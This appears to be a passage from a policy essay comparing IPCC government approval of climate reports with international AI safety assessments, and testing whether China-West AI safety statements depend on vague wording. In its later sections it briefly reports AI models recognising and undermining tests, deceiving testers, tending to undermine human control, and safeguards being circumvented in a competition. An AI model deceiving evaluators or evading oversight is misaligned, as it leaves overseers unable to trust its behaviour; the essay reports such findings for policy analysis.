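The change to "about half" made the text vaguer but not wrong, since the draft had given 1,100 billion tonnes out of 2,000 billion, or 55%. China's doubt had some basis, because the figures for emissions from forests and land use are very uncertain.

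The deleted sentence on higher temperatures is the most relevant to AI, since frontier AI risk also concerns severe outcomes that scientists cannot rule out. The loss was small in this case because the authors had already widened the temperature range in the same paragraph, partly to show the uncertainty, and delegates kept that range.

China's request on the climate convention closely resembles its preference for handling AI through the UN, since in both cases it wants the forum where developing countries have the most votes to take priority.

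### What approval removes, softens and improves

Delegates cut the most text where they could not agree in time. IPCC authors who later wrote about Berlin gave this explanation for the missing income data, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*. The section on international cooperation shrank from two pages to half a page, partly because of the argument over the climate convention. The United States was on the other side of that argument, so China and its allies were not the only governments that reshaped the text.

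Some findings stayed in the report despite strong pressure. The draft attributed 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted to cover the period from 1970, expecting a lower share, and China wanted the sentence to cover all greenhouse gases. Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the IPCC, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction" of its responsibility. The final text gives a share of about 78% since 1970 and a similar share for 2000 to 2010. Several developing countries, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name, also tried to remove the finding that emissions would have to fall by 40–70% by 2050 to hold warming below 2°C. The finding stayed, with added numbers for less ambitious scenarios.

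Line-by-line approval sometimes made the summary clearer. The draft attributed about 75% of recent growth in emissions to "the energy supply and industry sectors", and Saudi Arabia complained that this singled out two sectors. The final version gives 47% for energy supply, 30% for industry, 11% for transport and 3% for buildings, and explains that the shares for industry and buildings rise if their indirect emissions are included. American delegates doubted that policymakers would understand the term "global commons". The authors and delegates moved it to a footnote and explained in the main text that anyone's emissions affect everyone else.

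The underlying chapters changed much less. Governments had no authority to rewrite them, so the chapters and the 100-page Technical Summary kept the income groups. Chapter authors made some changes to match the approved summary, as the IPCC noted in its official record of the session. Twelve countries, including India, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, registered reservations about the longer documents, according to *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman 2014). China, which had fought to keep the data out of the summary, was not among them.

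### The dispute over the timetable

Governments can also delay a report. Since January 2024, IPCC members have been unable to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment, which is now being prepared. Many governments want all three by 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in November of that year. Others want the reports on effects and mitigation to follow in 2029. Governments settled the timetable in less than two years in each of the six earlier cycles, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. This time they have gone almost three and a half years without one.

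China hosted one of the meetings, in Hangzhou in February 2025, and accounts of what it wanted differ. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), India, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and South Africa asked for a longer schedule, Kenya wanted more flexibility, and China asked only how the IPCC would align its work with future stocktakes. *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025) lists the Chinese hosts among those who pushed for a later deadline. In an article republished by Changemakr Asia, three delegates told the news site Climate Home that China's position in closed meetings did not match its public praise for climate science.

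China's question was reasonable. If a cycle lasts seven years, the reports after those timed for the 2028 stocktake would come in 2035, two years too late for the next stocktake. In 2017, the IPCC considered shorter cycles, longer cycles and special reports for the stocktakes, but its task group could not agree on any of them, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

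China's position became clearer at the Bangkok meeting in March 2026. It was one of ten governments that wanted the timetable on the agenda, along with Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, South Africa, Egypt, Algeria, Venezuela, Kenya and Burundi, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Carbon Brief also names China in the group that argued there for a longer timetable. The group said developing countries need more time to review and approve the reports.

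Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, accepted after Hangzhou that the objections were about the burden of reviewing drafts. The three delegates thought China and some other relatively rich developing countries feared the findings would increase pressure on them to cut emissions. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was "clearly" obstruction but also legitimate concern about who can take part. The argument about capacity is weaker for China, which has supplied more than 100 authors over the years, than for the poorer countries the group speaks for.

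Chinese scientists do not always take their government's side. In Lima in October 2025, Xiaoye Zhang, the Chinese co-chair of the climate science group, helped present a compromise that would have finished all three reports by September 2028. It failed, and positions on both sides were "entrenched", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025). The Chinese government also does not always side with the countries that resist most. In Hangzhou it joined Britain, Canada and others in supporting easy-to-read chapter overviews, which India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Algeria blocked.

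The sixth attempt to set a timetable failed in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, but not China, among the loudest voices for delay. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

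### Does approval make a report harder to disown?

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually concede that it slows and blunts the text, but argue that governments then find it hard to reject findings their own delegates accepted. The best evidence comes from the first global stocktake, which ended in 2023. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the discussions and pushed back against governments' arguments. They could cite approved findings that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal and that cutting emissions was relatively cheap. The finding on cost came from the 2022 mitigation report, whose summary governments had approved line by line in an online session.

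The Berlin reservations support the same conclusion. The 12 countries objected to documents they had not negotiated but accepted the summary, which they had negotiated. However, they had already removed the data they objected to from the summary, so they had little left to reject. The dispute over the timetable is also indirect evidence, because governments would have less reason to fight over the date if approved reports put no pressure on them.

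This evidence does not show that approval changes what governments do. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, expects reports published in time for the stocktake to put much more pressure on countries to strengthen its conclusions, but not to change their basic interests. Governments cited unapproved documents in the first stocktake, including analysis by the International Energy Agency and Oxfam. The United States approved the IPCC's summaries for decades, but this has not kept it involved. The panel's meeting in Hangzhou was the first it missed.

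### How far the comparison holds for AI

The three assessments give governments very different powers.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected leaders nominate authors | The chair picks the writers; governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | Candidates answer an open call; the Secretary-General proposes 40 and the General Assembly appoints them |
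| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers and chair | The 40 members |
| How often | A full cycle every six to seven years, with special reports in between | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates between them | Every year, with shorter briefs as needed |

Speed is the most obvious difference. An IPCC-style cycle that began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 would end between late 2029 and late 2030. Chinese tests in 2025 found little danger of AI-run cyberattacks, and those results were out of date within a year. Even the biodiversity panel, which also has governments approve its summaries, would be too slow, since it takes about three years to complete an assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

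The approval meeting need not take long. At Berlin's pace of 5.5 pages a day, delegates could finish a ten-page summary in two days. Writing and rounds of review take most of the time, and could be shorter for a narrower report. Deadlock is the greater danger, because a government could make much of an AI report useless just by delaying it for a year. Most of a climate report's findings would still be valid after the same delay.

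An AI report's authors would find it harder than IPCC authors to defend their findings against delegates' challenges. IPCC authors work from published research, so they can point to the studies behind a number when a delegate disputes it. Some of the most important evidence on AI comes from developers' own tests before release, and outsiders often cannot see the full results. An American or Chinese delegate could protect a company from their own country by disputing a finding that only that company can check.

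Military stakes make some AI findings harder to agree on than measurements of a country's emissions, which are not military secrets. For example, rivals can learn what a country's developers can do from a measurement of how well their model breaks into computer systems. The UN panel avoids part of this problem because its mandate excludes military AI, though criminals and armies use the same hacking skills.

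**The small number of countries that lead in AI** could make approval easier or harder. The draft Berlin summary attributed 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry to ten countries. In AI, the United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so an agreement between them would count for far more than one between any two governments on climate. But if the United States stayed away, as it did in Hangzhou, the others could approve a report that would not commit the country with the most computing power.

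China's requests in Berlin give some idea of what it would contest in an AI summary. Its own AI Safety Governance Framework already warns that models may deceive their testers, so it would have little reason to block a general finding about this. It would be more likely to object to a chart comparing the safeguards of Chinese and American models, as it did to the income groups, especially since the CAC has accused some countries of fabricating test reports about other countries' models. Beijing would probably also want text on developing countries' access to AI and on the UN's leading role. These are guesses based on how climate reports are approved. No global treaty yet assigns countries duties on AI, so China may have less reason to fight over each sentence now than it would once treaty negotiations began.

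Governments can already commit themselves without editing the science by signing a separate declaration, as China and the United States did at Bletchley, but this commits them only to broad statements. They could go further by approving a short summary after the scientists had published their own version, so that readers could see every deletion. Readers could make a similar comparison after Berlin because the chapters kept the income data, but they had to find it on their own because China and its allies had removed the references to it.

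## Does the agreement depend on vague wording?

Some of the agreement depends on vague wording. Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed statements about open-weight models and the pace of AI progress that almost anyone could accept. Another difficulty is that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. But the scientists have also endorsed measurements and a dated forecast that events could prove wrong.

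### What the critics suspect

The objection is that people sign the same sentence but mean different things by it, or agree only because the text leaves out the points they dispute. Such an agreement would fail as soon as someone had to act on it. The objection covers three separate faults.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, discusses the word "control" in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the Shanghai conference of July 2026. "Controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy, and it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati is not sure that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' worries about alignment (making AI behave as its makers intend).

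The scientists' own definition of loss of control is also wide. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues include both people passively giving up control and AI systems actively undermining it. An official who fears that people will stop thinking for themselves and an engineer who fears a model that copies itself could both support research on the subject, but they would fund different projects. The organisers encouraged some of this breadth. In the 2025 edition, SCAI described trying to be "inclusive" of the terminology that researchers from different fields suggested.

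The Singapore Consensus excludes AI policy and does not rank its research topics. Neither limit is hidden, but agreement on the topics the paper covers is not evidence of agreement on those it leaves out.

Governments provide the clearest example of agreement on claims too weak to deny. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the basis for trust and economic benefits. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

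The United States signed that declaration in the same month it withheld support from the International AI Safety Report. Its reasons are unknown, but one would expect this if backing the Report committed a government to more than signing the declaration did.

### Why loose agreement can still be useful

Three theories explain how people can cooperate without agreeing on everything. They do not excuse the same things.

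*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people settle legal disputes by agreeing on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. If an abstract idea divides them, they move to something more particular. For example, scientists in both London and Singapore supported screening orders for synthetic DNA. One scientist may fear terrorists and another a careless laboratory, but a supplier can check its orders without knowing who is right. Sunstein's idea does not justify agreements on something abstract, like "trustworthy AI", that leave the particulars open.

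Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the history of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, from 1907 to 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and the environment, but the museum also depended on amateur collectors, a wealthy patron, hired hands and university administrators, who all had their own purposes. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". Grinnell gave everyone precise rules for collecting specimens. The groups also shared "boundary objects", such as bird species and the map of California, which were flexible enough to serve each group's needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

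Standard forms are another kind of boundary object, and a shared form for reporting AI incidents could serve as one. A Chinese regulator might use it to check compliance and an American laboratory might use it to study how models fail, but they could still compare entries.

Not every vague phrase is a useful boundary object. Star later complained that people had focused on flexible meaning and neglected the concept's other requirements. Participants also need shared ways of working, and they have to move back and forth between a loose common version and precise local ones. "Loss of control" meets these requirements where laboratories turn it into specific tests, such as whether a model will copy itself, and compare the results.

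Negotiators use constructive ambiguity when they deliberately choose words that each side can read in its own way, so that they can sign now and leave the dispute for later. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established US-China diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises". The two governments have dealt with each other for decades without settling the difference.

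Vague wording would work badly for the AI incident channel that the two countries agreed to in September 2026. If only one side counted ordinary malfunctions as "loss of control", it would send many notices while the other might send none, and each could suspect the other of bad faith.

### A test with three questions

These questions help to separate definite agreement from loose wording:

1. **Could the sentence be false?** Someone should be able to describe an observation that would contradict it.
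2. **Does it rule out something a signatory wants to do?** If so, signing had a cost. A scientific finding can be definite without passing this question.
3. **Do the Chinese and English versions mean the same?** If not, the signatories may have agreed to different things.

The agreement depends on vague wording in two of the four passages in the table, mainly because almost nothing could show those two to be false. It does not depend on vague wording in the coding measurement or the cyberattack forecast.

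| Passage | Could it be false? | Does it rule out something a signatory wants? | Same in Chinese and English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Report, on coding tasks of about half an hour | Yes | No | No official Chinese version |
| The Report, on AI progress to 2030 | Barely | No | No official Chinese version |
| Singapore Consensus, on open and closed models | Barely | No | A faithful translation would be equally loose |
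| London scientists' statement, on cyberattacks within a year | Yes | Not alone, but the measures proposed with it do | Nearly |

In the Report's 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably do some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Researchers can check this by timing programmers on a set of tasks and recording which ones an agent completes. Growth from 10 minutes to 30 in a year means doubling about every seven and a half months. At that pace the figure would reach about 90 minutes in February 2027, which researchers can also check.

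The weak point is the word "reliably", because the passage gives no threshold for it. Suppose an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 50% of tasks that take two and a half hours. A researcher who requires an 80% success rate would report that the agent reliably completes half-hour tasks, while one who accepts 50% would report two and a half hours.

Two months after the Report, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. Stronger models had appeared by then, but part of the difference between the two statements probably comes from the signatories describing what the best systems can do instead of what they do reliably. The Report's sentence is still specific enough to test, because anyone who supplied a threshold could check it.

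Bengio and colleagues also write that AI progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Hardly any course of events would contradict this. A scientist who gives a slowdown a 60% chance, steady progress 35% and dramatic acceleration 5% could sign the sentence, and so could one who gives them 5%, 25% and 70%. But a government would prepare very differently depending on which scientist it trusted.

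The sentence has some content, because anyone certain of a plateau would have to reject it. It is useful for showing how little experts can rule out, but it is not a forecast. The parts of the Report that events could prove wrong are its more specific scenarios and forecasts, which draw on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute mentioned in Bengio's foreword.

The 2026 edition has no official Chinese translation, so Chinese readers depend on paraphrases. Xiao Qian summarised two of its findings in an essay for Tsinghua CISS in March 2026. The summary of the finding on biological weapons is close to the original. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues wrote that both malicious actors and "state-associated groups" were using AI tools, but Xiao mentions only malicious actors. The omission suits an essay about non-state actors, though readers who know the Report only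 through Xiao's summary would not learn that it also refers to hackers linked to governments.

**Open and closed models.** In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues write that there are dangers in releasing the weights of some models and in keeping others closed, and that some might be very risky either way. A Chinese company with an open model and an American company with a closed one can both agree with this without changing anything, because each can claim that its own model would be dangerous if handled the other way. The passage would be specific enough if it named a capability, for example by stating that nobody should release the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

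Four members of the Singapore steering committee, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, had already agreed on much more in the London statement, which they signed a month before the Singapore meeting. It calls for testing and, where warranted, delayed release of models with advanced hacking skills. The signatories described such delays as particularly important for open-weight models. The Singapore text had more than 100 contributors, including employees of companies with opposing commercial interests, and it excluded policy. These differences explain its looser wording better than disagreement between Chinese and Western scientists does.

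The London signatories predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors with "minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua AIR published the English text with an official Chinese translation. The word "certain" is vague, since access to one or two techniques might be enough to fulfill the prediction. But the prediction would be wrong if no such group had gained any of these capabilities by April 2027.

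The measures proposed with the forecast would restrict companies in both countries, although the forecast alone would not. The signatories wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for testing and delay through "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". However, the four signatories whom Tsinghua names are academics, so most of the burden would fall on other people.

The Chinese and English versions of the forecast nearly match:

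- **Who would gain the capabilities.** "Minimal capacity" became "extremely limited resources" in Chinese, while Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) has "minimal technical capacity". A rich criminal gang with no programmers would fit the last description but not the Chinese one.
- **What counts as a non-state actor.** The English footnote includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that a government hires to hack could therefore count in English but not in Chinese.
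- **How certain the forecast is.** Both official texts use "will". Tsinghua AIR's own Chinese introduction has *youwang*, roughly "is expected to", a phrase that writers normally keep for welcome developments.

None of these differences reverses the warning. The definition of a non-state actor would matter most if governments turned the statement into a treaty, because each could argue that its own contractors fell outside the definition.

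### What *anquan* does to a sentence

In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from a system's own faults or behaviour, while security means protection against deliberate attackers and, in politics, against threats to the state. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so Chinese readers have to work out which is meant from context.

A passage in Xiao's essay shows how the distinction between "safety" and "security" can be lost in Chinese. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Xiao gives both names in Chinese as 人工智能安全研究所, so only the English words in brackets show the change.

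Xiao describes the wider move from safety to security by translating "AI security" as *anquanhua*, the usual Chinese term for securitisation, or treating an issue as a matter of national security. An English reader of "AI security" would probably think of hackers and weapons, but Xiao's Chinese term implies a criticism. The essay develops this criticism by arguing that the change has weakened international cooperation on AI safety.

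The word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", also appears in the joint statements. In Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that states should recognise AI safety as a "global public good", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Chinese version could also mean that AI security is a global public good.

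China's AI Safety Governance Framework shows how broadly *anquan* can be used. In version 3.0, TC260 gives one section the English title "Inherent safety risks of AI" and includes in it the risk that foreign export controls will cut off supplies of chips and software. This fits *anquan*, because losing supplies can threaten a country's security. It makes little sense in English, where a foreign trade rule cannot be an inherent safety risk of AI. If a Chinese official read the Venice sentence as broadly, a steady supply of chips would be part of the global public good, which the American signatories are very unlikely to have meant.

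In this case, the rest of the document reduces the ambiguity. The Venice signatories asked for emergency preparedness, safety assurances from developers, and research on how to verify those assurances. These proposals point to safety in either language. A single sentence quoted without them is easier to misread.

### Replies to the charge

The strongest argument that the agreement does not depend on vague wording is that much of the text is technical. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.), for example, cites a competition whose participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Chinese and American readers cannot take that finding to mean different things.

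Even passages with specific numbers can differ between the English and Chinese versions. The English version of the London statement ends by warning that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so the money is about ten times lower and the lives about ten times higher. This is probably a translation error, since Chinese groups large numbers differently from English. A similar error in a phrase like "robust governance" would be harder to spot and could go unnoticed for years.

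Scientists can express uncertainty without evading a question. Bengio and colleagues write that it is unclear how reliably future models will recognise well-designed tests, but that such recognition has already undermined some existing tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, concluded that its evaluations of Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. From these statements, a reader learns what is known, what is not, and why. The sentence on progress to 2030 also expresses uncertainty, but it gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how likely each outcome is.

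Loose wording covers disagreements among Western scientists as well as between the West and China. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers define alignment in many ways, not all of them compatible. A common definition refers to an AI system's goals and values, but scientists barely know whether today's systems have any, so most research covers only behaviour. The Report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has signed several warnings about losing control of AI, as well as Thomas Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan, who are much more sceptical of such warnings. These disagreements weaken the suspicion that Chinese signatories in particular mean something else, but they don't make the loose passages any more informative.

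Signatories can also agree on a definite claim and still disagree widely about the risk. Two CAICT staff members, including Wei Kai, the head of its AI institute, signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025, which says that some existing AI systems already tend to undermine human control. Four months later, CAICT gave loss of control a fairly low priority. The two positions are consistent because the statement did not include a probability of disaster, on which CAICT and the other signatories might well have disagreed.

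The scientists made their most restrictive proposal at their Beijing meeting in March 2024. According to IDAIS, the signatories wanted to ban AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks. One signatory was Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI. In August 2026, his company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. It is unclear whether the proposed ban would cover GLM-5.3, because "enable" could mean anything from helping an expert to carrying out a whole attack.
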